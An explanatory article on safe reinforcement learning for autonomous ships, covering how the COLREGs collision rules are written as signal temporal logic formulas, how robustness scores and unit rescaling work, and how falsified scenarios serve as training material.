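# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous ships: formal collision rules and training on falsifying scenarios

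## Ships, collision rules and learned controllers

An autonomous ship can observe the traffic around it, choose a course and speed, and carry out that choice without a person at the helm. Safe reinforcement learning for such ships studies how to train the steering controller by trial and error so that the ship reaches its destination and obeys the traffic rules of the sea. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, give the usual motive. They cite the European Maritime Safety Agency, which traced more than 53 percent of maritime accidents between 2014 and 2020 to human actions, though this figure does not show that a machine would have avoided those accidents.

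The traffic rules for ships are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which date from 1972 and took effect in 1977. They apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, maintains them, and its overview, *COLREG*, lists 41 rules. Rules 4 to 19 govern steering and sailing, and most of the others cover lights, sound signals and definitions. The drafters had human crews in mind. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recounts how IMO has since defined four degrees of ship autonomy and worked on a separate code for autonomous ships. However, the COLREGs remain the standard that a learned controller has to meet.

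### One crossing encounter

Suppose that two power-driven ships (ships propelled by machinery) meet in open water in good visibility. One heads north at 7.5 meters per second, about 15 knots. The other starts 5 km north and 5 km east of the first and heads west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, both reach the same point after eleven minutes. These speeds and distances fall within the ranges that *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) used for its simulated crossings.

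An officer on the northbound ship would see the westbound ship stay 45 degrees off the starboard (right-hand) bow as the distance shrinks. Under Rule 7, as reprinted by the US ocean agency NOAA in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a compass bearing that does not appreciably change counts as a risk of collision. Under Rule 15, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead. The northbound ship is therefore the give-way vessel. It must act early and substantially, changing course or speed enough for the other ship to notice. The westbound ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed.

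If the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, it passes behind the other at a distance of about 1.8 km (ignoring the time the turn itself takes). If it makes the same turn five minutes later, the distance is about 1 km. Müller and colleagues draw a protected circle with a radius of 900 meters around each ship and end the simulation when the circles meet, so by their standard the early turn just succeeds and the late one fails.

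The stand-on vessel's duty also changes during an encounter. It may maneuver once it is clear that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must maneuver once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

Crossing is one of three encounter types that the COLREGs distinguish for two power-driven ships in sight of each other:

| Encounter | How the ships meet | Who gives way | Who stands on |
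|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Their courses cross, with risk of collision | The ship that has the other on its starboard side | The other ship |
| Head-on | They approach on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both; each turns to starboard | Neither |
| Overtaking | One comes up on the other from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship, on either side | The ship it overtakes |

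### Why the rules are hard to program

When a northbound and a westbound ship are crossing on a collision course, the westbound ship must hold its course and the northbound ship must give way. A controller must therefore determine its ship's role before it can comply with the rules, and a small difference in geometry can reverse that role. If a ship approaches another from 20 degrees behind its starboard beam, the two are crossing and the ship ahead must give way. At 25 degrees behind the beam, the approaching ship is overtaking and must itself give way. When a third ship is present, one ship can be required to hold its course for one neighbor and turn away for the other, which it cannot do at the same time. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) considers only two ships because the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve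 such conflicts.

A ship's duties can also depend on how an encounter began, so current positions and speeds are not always enough to determine them. For example, an overtaking ship must give way until it is finally past and clear, even if the bearing between the two ships later looks like that of a crossing. Compliance cannot be judged immediately either, because a give-way vessel has some time to act. With the time limits that Müller and colleagues chose, compliance is judged three and a half minutes after the encounter begins.

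Some of the rules also use words that a programmer has to replace with quantities. Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" at all times and lists what to consider: visibility, traffic density, stopping distance, wind, sea and current, depth of water, and the limits of the radar. It gives no number, even in the current printed edition, *COLREG* (2026). Other rules refer to "ample time" and "good seamanship", and Rule 2 allows departures from the rules where immediate danger makes them necessary. Both ship studies require a turn of at least 20 degrees where the rules call for a readily apparent change. Krasowski and Althoff reduce safe speed to an upper limit, which their simulated ship cannot exceed anyway. These choices may well be sensible, but a controller that satisfies them complies with one interpretation of the COLREGs, and a court or an experienced master might interpret the rules differently.

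### Learning to steer by trial and error

A conventional planner computes a new route every few seconds by solving an optimization problem. Krasowski and Althoff observe that formal traffic rules often produce constraints that such planners handle badly. Reinforcement learning (RL) moves most of the computation into a training phase, in which a controller tries actions and gradually favors those that earn the most reward.

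In the crossing encounter, the *state* consists of the position, heading, speed and turning rate of both ships. The controller of Müller and colleagues receives eleven numbers derived from the state, which describe the ship's own speed and turning rate, the distance and direction of the other ship, that ship's speed and relative heading, and the distance and direction of the destination. Every 15 simulated seconds, the controller outputs an *action*, here a forward acceleration and an angular acceleration. The simulator then moves both ships and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher for progress toward the destination and lower for a broken rule or an overlap of the protected circles. An *episode* is one run from the starting positions to arrival, overlap or the time limit of 20 minutes. The *policy* is the function that maps the ship's observations to actions. In this study it is a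 neural network whose outputs define a probability distribution over actions, so that the ship tries different actions in the same situation during training.

Training aims to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters at sea because the consequences of a decision arrive slowly. Müller and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a penalty that arrives 44 steps (eleven minutes) after a decision still counts at about 64 percent of its full size. With γ at 0.9 it would count at about 1 percent, and the policy would have almost no incentive to turn early.

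Both ship studies train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO runs the current policy and records a batch of experience. For each recorded action, it estimates whether the outcome was better or worse than the average expected from that situation, then adjusts the network to make better actions more likely and worse ones less likely. Because estimates from a single batch can be wrong, PPO removes the benefit of moving an action's likelihood beyond a narrow band around its old value. Müller and colleagues set this band at 10 percent either way. PPO then discards the batch, collects a new one with the updated policy, and repeats the process.

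### Why training happens in simulation, and on invented encounters

A policy that learns this way has to collide to learn that collisions are bad. Krasowski and Althoff trained ordinary RL agents for three million steps each and penalized every collision, but the collision rate stayed at around 5 percent throughout training. Even if every episode had run to its limit of 170 steps, each agent would have had nearly 900 collisions. Training also requires a lot of experience. Müller and colleagues train each policy for 20 million steps of 15 seconds, or about nine and a half years of continuous sailing. Unrestricted exploration is therefore confined to simulators, which differ from the real sea. Waltz and Okhrin, for example, assume no wind, waves or currents, and list transfer to real ships as an open problem.

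A simulator still needs scenarios, and recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters. Ships above certain sizes must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts position, course and speed, and archives of these broadcasts are large. Krasowski and Althoff searched about 30 gigabytes of AIS data from January 2019, covering three large open-sea areas off the US coast, for pairs of ships that came within 5 km of each other and whose paths crossed. They found 49 critical encounters, whereas they constructed 2,000 artificial ones in minutes.

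The recorded encounters were also milder. An RL agent with no knowledge of the rules beyond the collision penalty collided in 3.1 percent of the artificial test scenarios but in only 0.4 percent of the recorded ones, where it also broke the rules less than a third as often. The count of 49 depends on the choice of open water and on the filter, which excludes ships that met on nearly parallel tracks, so it does not measure danger at sea in general. The direction of these results is hardly surprising, because competent crews turn early, and the resulting records contain little from which a policy could learn what happens when a crew does not.

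Researchers therefore invent the training encounters. Their choice of scenarios is part of the training method, because a policy can only learn to handle situations that occur often enough during training.

### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the prevalent approach to safe RL as maximizing expected cumulative reward subject to safety constraints. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly for any learning process that considers safety as well as performance, during training, operation or both. The broader usage covers three aims that are easy to confuse, because a paper can report success at any of them as "safe" behavior.

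The most modest aim is fewer violations on average. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, and training balances these penalties against the reward for arriving sooner. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes this as encouraging safety. The method needs no model of how ships move, but it doesn't prevent the policy from committing a violation when the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

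A more demanding aim is to keep violations below a set limit, which can apply either to the average number of violations per voyage or to the share of voyages with a violation. If a policy commits at most 0.05 violations per voyage on average, at most 5 percent of voyages can contain a violation, because each such voyage contains at least one. But if the limit is only that at most 5 percent of voyages may contain a violation, each of those voyages could contain twenty, for an average of one per voyage. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Brunke and colleagues place them on different levels, with limits on expected cost in the same weak class as penalties.

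The probability of keeping the rules also depends on the period it covers. If failures were independent, a ship that keeps the rules with 99 percent probability at each of 80 steps would complete only 45 percent of its episodes without a violation.

The strictest aim is to have no violations under stated assumptions. Krasowski and colleagues call such methods provably safe and require the guarantee to hold both during and after training. The guarantee depends on a model that covers everything the real ship and its surroundings might do, and it does not hold where the model is wrong. Krasowski and Althoff assume open sea without obstacles or traffic lanes, a single other ship, known ship dynamics, error-free observation of the other ship, and a starting situation in which no collision rule yet applies.

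A perfect test score is weaker evidence than such a proof. If a policy without any guarantee broke no rule in 600 scenarios, the number Krasowski and Althoff set aside for testing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. But a proof guarantees nothing outside its assumptions, where a well-tested policy may still perform well.

The appropriate aim depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) favors hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, and soft ones during exploration in simulation. It recommends combining them, with soft penalties while the policy trains and a hard filter on its actions once it operates. That seems right in principle for ships, although the filter needs an accurate model and tends to make the ship more cautious than necessary.

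All three aims require a computer to recognize violations. Once a collision rule is written in a formal language such as temporal logic, which can express conditions over time, researchers can use the formula in three ways. They can use it to reward the policy for complying, which by itself serves the aim of fewer violations on average. They can impose it as a constraint, either by limiting violations during training or by checking every action before the ship carries it out. They can also use it for falsification, in which an algorithm steers the other ship in the way most likely to make the learned controller break the rule. Falsification supplies the difficult encounters that traffic records lack, and Müller and colleagues use them as training material, but it proves nothing about scenarios the algorithm never tried.

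## Writing the collision rules as temporal-logic formulas

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A *predicate* is a basic condition, such as "the other ship is on my right", that is true or false at each moment. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (if … then) combine predicates into formulas. A computer can check a formula against a record of the ships' positions, headings and speeds at regular time steps.

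Ship rules mostly use three temporal operators. *Always* is written G. The formula G[0, 20 min](distance > 1.8 km) is true if the ships are more than 1.8 km apart at every time step of the next 20 minutes. *Eventually* is written F. The formula F[0, 2 min](heading 20° to the right of the old one) is true if the ship has turned that far at one or more time steps in the next two minutes. *Until* is written U. The formula (course held) U (other ship past) is true if the ship holds its course at every time step until the other has passed. The times in brackets count from the moment the computer checks the formula. An operator without brackets covers the rest of the record.

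In logic, the if-then formula A ⇒ B means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. A ship that never meets another therefore satisfies every rule about encounters. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and it can inflate a compliance rate.

Krasowski and Althoff (2021) were, to their knowledge, the first to write the COLREGs in temporal logic, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*. They used metric temporal logic, whose predicates are either true or false. Müller and colleagues rewrote the give-way rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which has the same operators, but every predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold. STL can therefore also be used to calculate robustness, a number that measures how close a ship came to breaking a rule.

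### The crossing rule, piece by piece

The *ego vessel* is the ship whose controller is under test. Whether it must give way in a crossing depends on three predicates, one each for the other ship's position, the other ship's heading and the risk of collision.

The position predicate is true when the other ship lies between two lines from the ego vessel, one 5 degrees to the right of the bow and one 112.5 degrees to the right. The second line, 22.5 degrees behind the beam, separates crossing from overtaking. The heading predicate is true when the other ship points between 5 and 175 degrees to the left of the ego vessel's heading. In the crossing of the northbound and westbound ships, the westbound ship lies 45 degrees to the right and points 90 degrees to the left, so both predicates are true from the start.

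The collision risk takes more geometry. The formulas test it with a *velocity obstacle*, the set of relative velocities that would bring two ships too close if both held course and speed. For the northbound ship, the construction goes as follows:

1. Shrink the northbound ship to a point, and draw a circle around the westbound ship whose radius is the sum of both protected radii. With the 900-meter circles of Müller and colleagues, this is 1.8 km. The point reaches the large circle exactly when the two original circles would touch.
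2. Draw the two lines from the point that just touch the large circle. They enclose a cone that points at the westbound ship. If the ships are a distance d apart, each line lies arcsin(1.8 km / d) away from the middle of the cone.
3. Subtract the westbound ship's velocity from the northbound ship's. The protected circles will eventually touch if this relative velocity points into the cone.
4. Divide d by the relative speed, and count the risk only if the result is at most the look-ahead time of 420 seconds.

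The 2021 version shifts the cone by the other ship's velocity and tests the ego vessel's own velocity, which is equivalent. However, it draws its circles around the hulls, so it allows much closer passes. It also reverses the inequality for the last step. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct inequality.

At the start of the example, the ships are 7.1 km apart and the relative velocity of 10.6 meters per second points straight at the westbound ship. The predicate is false because a collision is still eleven minutes away. It becomes true after a little over four minutes, when the distance is about 4.5 km. If an officer turns 30 degrees at the start, the rule is never triggered, so this prudent turn satisfies the formula only vacuously.

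A brief coincidence of positions and headings should not create a duty, so the encounter must also persist. The predicate *persistent crossing* is true at a time step if there is no crossing at that step but there is one at every step from the next until 60 seconds later. Krasowski and Althoff first called these 60 seconds the reaction time. In 2024 they explained that this is the time an operator would need to decide whether the encounter will last, not the fastest possible human response. As a side effect, the formula never applies to a crossing that is already under way when a record begins, because the predicate requires a step without a crossing first. Similarly, a ship that ends the risk by turning to port within the first minute has no duty to turn to starboard.

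What remains is the duty itself. The ego vessel must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard, and the collision risk must be gone by a deadline. With the values of Müller and colleagues, the full crossing rule is:

```
G( persistent_crossing  ⇒
     ( F[60 s, 135 s] turned_20_degrees_to_starboard
       ∧ F[60 s, 210 s] ¬collision_possible ) )
```

In words, the formula requires that whenever during the voyage a crossing begins in which the ego vessel must give way, and it lasts at least 60 seconds, the ego vessel must be at least 20 degrees to the right of its earlier heading at some time between 60 and 135 seconds after the crossing begins. Also, at some time between 60 and 210 seconds after it begins, the two ships must no longer be on course to come too close within seven minutes.

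The second half of the duty is often harder. When two ships of equal speed cross at right angles, a turn by one rotates the relative velocity by only half as much. If the northbound ship waits the full 60 seconds, the cone widens to 28 degrees on either side, and the ship has to turn about 56 degrees to get clear (ignoring the time the turn takes). A turn of 20 degrees would be visible to the other crew but would leave the ships on course to enter each other's protected circles.

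### The other encounters and the stand-on vessel

The head-on and overtaking formulas have the same structure but different predicates. In a head-on encounter, the other ship lies within 5 degrees of the bow and its heading is within 5 degrees of exactly opposite. In an overtaking encounter, the ego vessel is faster, lies in the other ship's rear sector and has a heading within 67.5 degrees of the other's. The ego vessel may turn to either side when overtaking.

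The stand-on rule uses *until*:

```
G( stand_on  ⇒  ( no_turning  U  ¬stand_on ) )
```

Under this formula, whenever the ego vessel becomes the stand-on vessel, it must stay within 10 degrees of its heading at that moment until the duty ends. The duty applies when another ship is crossing from the left or overtaking and there is a collision risk within 420 seconds. The law also requires a stand-on vessel to hold its speed, but the formula restricts only its course. The formula also has no exception for when the give-way vessel fails to act. Krasowski and Althoff left out the stand-on vessel's last-minute maneuver for that case in 2021 because the law describes it too vaguely, and added a separate emergency rule in 2024. Müller and colleagues avoid the difficulty by training only on the three give-way rules.

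### Numbers that the law does not supply

The angle of 22.5 degrees behind the beam comes from the COLREGs. The researchers had to choose almost everything else.

| Quantity | 2021 formulas | 2024 revision | Müller and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest turn that counts | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| Time an encounter must last | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Look-ahead for collision risk | 420 s | 420 s | 420 s |
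| Maneuver time | 60 s | 70 s | 75 s |
| Resulting deadline for the turn | 120 s | 130 s | 135 s |
| Resulting deadline for ending the risk | 180 s | 200 s | 210 s |
| Heading change allowed to a stand-on vessel | 10° | 10° | rule not used |

Krasowski and Althoff based their values on the COLREGs and on expert knowledge. They point out that with a value of 420 seconds, a ship at 15 knots has to act when a crossing ship is about 4.5 km away, which may be too cautious near the shore.

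These choices can determine whether a borderline voyage complies with the rule. Suppose the northbound ship does nothing for 105 seconds after the collision risk arises, then turns to starboard at 1 degree per second until it is heading east. Measured from when the risk arises, it has turned 20 degrees after 125 seconds and leaves the velocity obstacle, drawn with the 900-meter circles, after about 185 seconds. The ships pass about 1.9 km apart. The ship misses both deadlines and breaks the rule if the maneuver time is 60 seconds, but meets both and complies if it is 70 seconds.

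Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in simulation. They built a model of ships that follow the rules and ran it in 2,000 dangerous two-ship encounters, once with container ships and once with tankers. They had already raised the maneuver time to 90 seconds. The container ships obeyed all the rules in 95 percent of cases and the tankers in 85 percent, although no ships collided. The tanker's top turning rate is about a quarter of the container ship's, so even at full rate it needs some 45 seconds to turn 20 degrees. With another 15 seconds of maneuver time, the tankers' compliance rose to 98 percent for the crossing rule and 92 percent for all the rules, which suggests that much of their apparent rule-breaking came from a time limit too short for the ship.

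Stating the rules with explicit numbers also lets readers check them for conflicts. The 2021 rule set includes a safe-distance rule, under which a collision must never be possible within 300 seconds. Its crossing rule takes effect 420 seconds before a possible collision and gives the ship 180 seconds to end the risk. A ship that used all 180 seconds would be 240 seconds from a collision, which would break the safe-distance rule. The 2024 revision replaced the safe-distance rule with the emergency rule.

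### The formulas on recorded traffic

Krasowski and Althoff tested the rules on real voyages, using AIS data from January 2019 for 364 vessels off Florida, 447 off the middle of the US East Coast and 487 off the upper West Coast. They selected moving vessels whose tracks came within 0.03 degrees of latitude or longitude of each other (2 to 3 km) in a ten-minute window, and interpolated the broadcasts to one position every ten seconds. The scenarios contain two to four vessels and last 10 to 106 minutes. Compliance with the individual rules was mostly between 98 and 100 percent. On average, 98 percent of the vessels obeyed all six rules.

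This is good evidence that the formulas rarely classify ordinary seamanship as a violation, but weak evidence that crews obey the rules when they apply, because the rates include vacuous satisfaction, where a vessel passes because the rule never applied to it. Many of these ships may never have been on a collision course, since Krasowski and Althoff later found only 49 critical encounters in AIS data from the same month. If a rule applied to one vessel in twenty, an overall rate of 98 percent would be compatible with only 60 percent compliance among those vessels. The rates also do not show whether failures reflect poor steering or errors in the evaluation, since interpolation can distort a track and the formula itself may be wrong.

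### The same law in different formulas

Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, instead wanted to test a finished collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They wrote STL requirements for safe distance, mission completion and compliance with the COLREGs. They needed a score from each simulation to decide which one to run next, so a yes-or-no verdict would have been of limited use.

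Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) extended that work at DNV, a Norwegian ship classification company, in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*. They concentrate on Rule 17, which governs the stand-on vessel. They draw circles around this vessel to mark where the other ship would be seven, five and two minutes before the closest approach. While the other ship is outside the seven-minute circle, the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed within set limits. It may maneuver once the other ship enters that circle, and must maneuver once the other ship enters the five-minute circle. The other ship should never enter the two-minute circle. The formula itself tests the outermost and innermost circles. Extra circles based on the other ship's size cover slow approaches from behind, where the distance between the ships changes very little in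 a few minutes.

The 2025 formula follows the law more closely than the 2021 stand-on formula because it reproduces the three stages of the stand-on vessel's duty. The two also judge some maneuvers differently. If a stand-on vessel turns 30 degrees to starboard six minutes before a collision, it breaks the 2021 rule, because its duty to hold course began at seven minutes. The 2025 formula allows the turn, because the vessel is free to turn from seven minutes on. At eight minutes, the 2021 formula allows the same turn and the 2025 formula forbids it. Pedersen and colleagues call their time limits examples, and other values would remove this conflict. Still, saying that a vessel "complies with Rule 17" means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

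### Does a formula distort the law?

Writing a collision rule as a formula fixes one reading of it, though the drafters left room for judgment. Pedersen and colleagues hold that the vague terms in the COLREGs make a direct translation impossible. For example, they express Rule 2, which covers good seamanship and departures from the rules in immediate danger, as an STL requirement that the regions drawn around two ships never overlap. This requirement is easy to test but omits most of the rule's content.

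Formulas can also be wrong where the legal text is clear. In 2024, Krasowski and Althoff ranked the stand-on rule below the give-way rules, so a stand-on vessel becomes the give-way vessel if the other ship's course change triggers a give-way rule. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13(d), which keeps an overtaking ship responsible until it is past and clear. When a faster ship overtakes a slower one on the right and draws far enough forward, its position and heading can match those of a crossing ship, and the formulas then wrongly require the slower ship to give way.

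The 2021 definitions also leave gaps. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course with headings 8 degrees away from exactly opposite, so each sees the other about 4 degrees off its bow. Their headings are too far from opposite for a head-on encounter, and each ship is too nearly ahead of the other for a crossing, so no encounter rule applies to either. The COLREGs cover this case by telling a crew in doubt to treat the meeting as head-on.

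Krasowski and Althoff defend formalization by comparing it with the usual practice of building the COLREGs into a planner through cost functions or geometric thresholds. Such a planner also embodies one reading of the law, but an outsider can hardly tell which. A formula makes its reading explicit, and its parameters are easy to change. The objection about Rule 13(d) rather supports their case, because Pedersen and colleagues could compare one line of the ranking with one line of the law. The repair is also fairly clear, since the formula has to take into account that the encounter began as an overtaking.

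This addresses the complaint about hidden judgments better than the complaint about rigidity. Adding operators can let the formulas take past events into account, but no list of predicates can cover every situation in which a good seaman would depart from the rules. Some of the difficulty also comes from the law itself, which defines encounters only between two vessels. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring ships in real time, keeps to that limit.

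Adjustable parameters carry a risk because a developer whose ship fails can change the deadline instead of the controller. The longer maneuver times used since 2021 may be reasonable, given how slowly a tanker turns. But compliance with a formula is better evidence of safety if someone other than the developer has set the parameters, ideally from the behavior of competent crews. Pedersen and colleagues plan to adjust their parameters using AIS records, interviews with experienced navigators and studies of past accidents.

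## Measuring how close a ship came to breaking a rule

The *robustness* of a voyage is positive when the voyage satisfies the rule's formula and negative when it breaks it, and its magnitude is the margin by which it does so. If a rule requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, a yes-or-no check gives the same result for a ship that turned 19 degrees and a ship that never turned, while the robustness of the first is closer to zero.

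### From predicates to whole formulas

The robustness of a predicate is the distance between the measured quantity and its threshold. If a predicate requires more than 1.8 km between two ships, its robustness is 0.3 km when they are 2.1 km apart and −0.1 km when they are 1.7 km apart. The robustness of a longer formula follows from the values of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| ¬A (not) | The value of A with its sign reversed |
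| A ∧ B (and) | The smaller of the two values |
| A ∨ B (or) | The larger of the two values |
| A ⇒ B (if … then) | The larger of B and the reversed value of A |
| G A (always) | The smallest value of A in the time window |
| F A (eventually) | The largest value of A in the time window |
| A U B (until) | The best score of any step in the window, where a step scores the smaller of B at that step and the lowest value of A before it |

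The formula "course held until the other ship is past" gets a score at each time step. If the other ship is past with a margin of 10 at one step, and the margin for holding course has never fallen below 7 up to then, that step scores 7, the smaller of the two margins. At a later step, the other ship is past with a margin of 40, but the margin for holding course has dropped to 1 in the meantime, so that step scores 1. The formula as a whole gets the higher of these scores, 7.

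The sign of the value shows whether the rule was satisfied, because each logical operation keeps the sign matched to the truth value. A predicate's value is positive when its condition holds, and "not" reverses both the sign and the truth value. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, which is positive only if both are. "Or" takes the larger, which is positive if at least one is. "Always" and "eventually" work the same way, since they are a long "and" and a long "or" over time steps. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive value implies satisfaction and a negative value implies violation. If the value is exactly zero, the rule may have been satisfied or violated.

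Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) describe a software tool for computing robustness in *RTAMT*. They explain the size of a robustness value as roughly how much the recorded signal would have to change before the verdict changed. If two ships must always stay more than 1.8 km apart and their closest approach is 1.9 km, the robustness is 0.1 km, and measurement errors smaller than that cannot turn compliance into a violation.

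### A worked crossing

Four and a half minutes into the approach in the earlier example, the westbound ship is 3 km north and 3 km east of the northbound one, and both still travel at 7.5 meters per second. The crossing predicate joins its conditions with "and", so its robustness is the smallest of their margins.

Müller and colleagues express every margin in seconds. They divide distances by the ship's top speed (15 meters per second), angles by its top turning rate (0.015 radians per second) and differences in velocity by its top acceleration (0.12 meters per second squared).

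Two margins matter for the collision risk. The first concerns the look-ahead time. The ships are 4,243 meters apart and would have to close at 10.10 meters per second to cover that distance in 420 seconds. They are closing at 10.61 meters per second, 0.51 meters per second faster than required. Dividing this difference by 0.12 gives a margin of 4.2 seconds.

The second concerns the velocity obstacle, a cone whose edges each lie arcsin(1,800 / 4,243), or 25.1 degrees, from its center line. The relative velocity points along the center line, so its distance from either edge is 10.61 × sin 25.1° = 4.5 meters per second, which converts to 37.5 seconds.

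| Condition | Margin as measured | Margin in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Other ship is right of the line 5° off the bow | 2,727 m | 182 |
| Other ship is forward of the line 112.5° off the bow | 3,920 m | 261 |
| Other ship's heading is between 5° and 175° to the left | 1.48 rad | 99 |
| Relative velocity is inside the cone | 4.5 m/s | 37.5 |
| Collision is at most 420 seconds away | 0.51 m/s | 4.2 |

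The crossing predicate therefore has a robustness of 4.2 seconds, and the other values don't affect it. If the relative velocity were only 1 meter per second from the edge of the cone (8.3 seconds), the robustness would still be 4.2 seconds.

The duty to turn works the same way. If the northbound ship never turns, it is 20 degrees (0.349 radians) short of the required change of heading, and dividing 0.349 by 0.015 gives a margin of −23 seconds. A 12-degree turn leaves it 8 degrees short, with a margin of −9 seconds, and a 30-degree turn gives +12 seconds. In their simulations, Müller and colleagues found a cluster of scores near −20, which they attribute to ships that attempted no maneuver, and the −23 seconds calculated here is consistent with that explanation.

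### Why the margins are in seconds

Taking the minimum or maximum of two numbers means little if one is in meters and the other in radians. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that mixing units leaves robustness without a direct physical interpretation. It also causes *masking*, in which the quantity with the larger numbers hides the other.

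Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, illustrate the problem with a car that must go faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin for engine speed can be in the thousands, while the margin for the car's speed is in the tens. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour raises the threshold to 240,000 and makes the imbalance worse, although the car behaves the same.

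Masking would also affect the crossing rule, which requires both a turn and an end to the collision risk. Suppose the northbound ship holds its course. With the 15-second time steps of Müller and colleagues, it comes closest to ending the risk at the start of the permitted period, when it fails by 1.35 meters per second. It fails the turning requirement by 0.35 radians. Without rescaling, the score is the lower value, −1.35, and a ship that then turned 12 degrees would get the same score. If the programmer measured angles in degrees, the missing turn would contribute −20 and determine the score instead. When both failures are converted to seconds, the collision risk contributes −11 and the missing turn −23. The missing turn now determines the score, and a 12-degree turn raises it to −11.

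Müller and colleagues describe the rescaled margin as approximately the time that ships would need to satisfy or violate the predicate under worst-case conditions. The approximation can be rough because their simulated ship has a limit on how quickly it can start to turn. From a steady course, it needs about 53 seconds to turn 20 degrees, more than twice the margin of 23 seconds. The scale makes the parts of the rule comparable, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the time left.

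The rescaled margin also differs from *time robustness*, which *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) defines by how long a predicate keeps its truth value before or after a given moment. In the worked crossing, the collision risk has existed for 20 seconds, so its time robustness looking backward is 20 seconds, while its rescaled margin is 4.2.

Other remedies for masking have different costs:

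- *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness to a number between 0 and 1, using the range that each formula can take. This can change the order of two signals, so the one with the lower score is not necessarily closer to a violation in absolute terms.
- *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) passes every predicate margin through the tanh function, which compresses it to between −1 and 1. Extreme values then do little damage, but large margins become almost indistinguishable, which would leave a search with little guidance when it starts far from a violation.
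- Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison. Their search for violations works on one part of the formula at a time, and a learning rule chooses the part on which it has made the most progress relative to that part's own scale. Changing the units had almost no effect on its success.

Dividing each margin by the ship's physical limits is simpler than these methods and keeps the margin's sign. It seems reasonable for a rule that involves only a few kinds of quantity.

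### What the minimum and maximum hide

Even when predicates have comparable units, robustness depends on only one of them at a single moment. A ship that enters the forbidden distance for 15 seconds scores the same as one that stays there for ten minutes if their closest approaches are equal. Small changes to anything other than the critical value also leave the score unchanged, which hinders algorithms that use derivatives to improve a trajectory.

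Smooth approximations let several values contribute to the score. The most common one replaces the maximum of m values z₁, …, zₘ with (1/β) log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₘ)), where a larger β brings the result closer to the true maximum. A corresponding formula approximates the minimum. With β set to 0.1 per second, the crossing predicate's score above would be 3.5 seconds instead of 4.2, and about 7 percent of its sensitivity would come from the distance to the edges of the cone.

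The approximate maximum can exceed the true one by up to log(m)/β, which is enough to reverse the verdict on whether a ship met a rule. The ship must have turned within a period of six time steps. If it is only 12 degrees off its old heading at every step, the exact robustness of the turning requirement is −9 seconds but the smooth value is +9, so an optimizer would treat the turn as sufficient.

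*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu et al., 2026) compared ways to avoid this error. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to stay out of a zone near a person until it had picked up a part. The arm entered the zone for about 0.3 seconds and then waited outside. The researchers extended the whole task from 10 to 80 seconds and measured how much of the score's sensitivity still came from the moments of violation. The exact robustness was −0.050.

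| Score | Value | Sensitivity on the violation, 10 s task | Sensitivity on the violation, 80 s task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp (the formula above) | +0.023 | 22% | 4% |
| Log-sum-exp minus its largest possible excess | −0.177 | 22% | 4% |
| Generalized mean, order (0, 1) | −0.0006 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Generalized mean, order (−10, 10) | −0.029 | 59% | 47% |
| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 100% | 100% |

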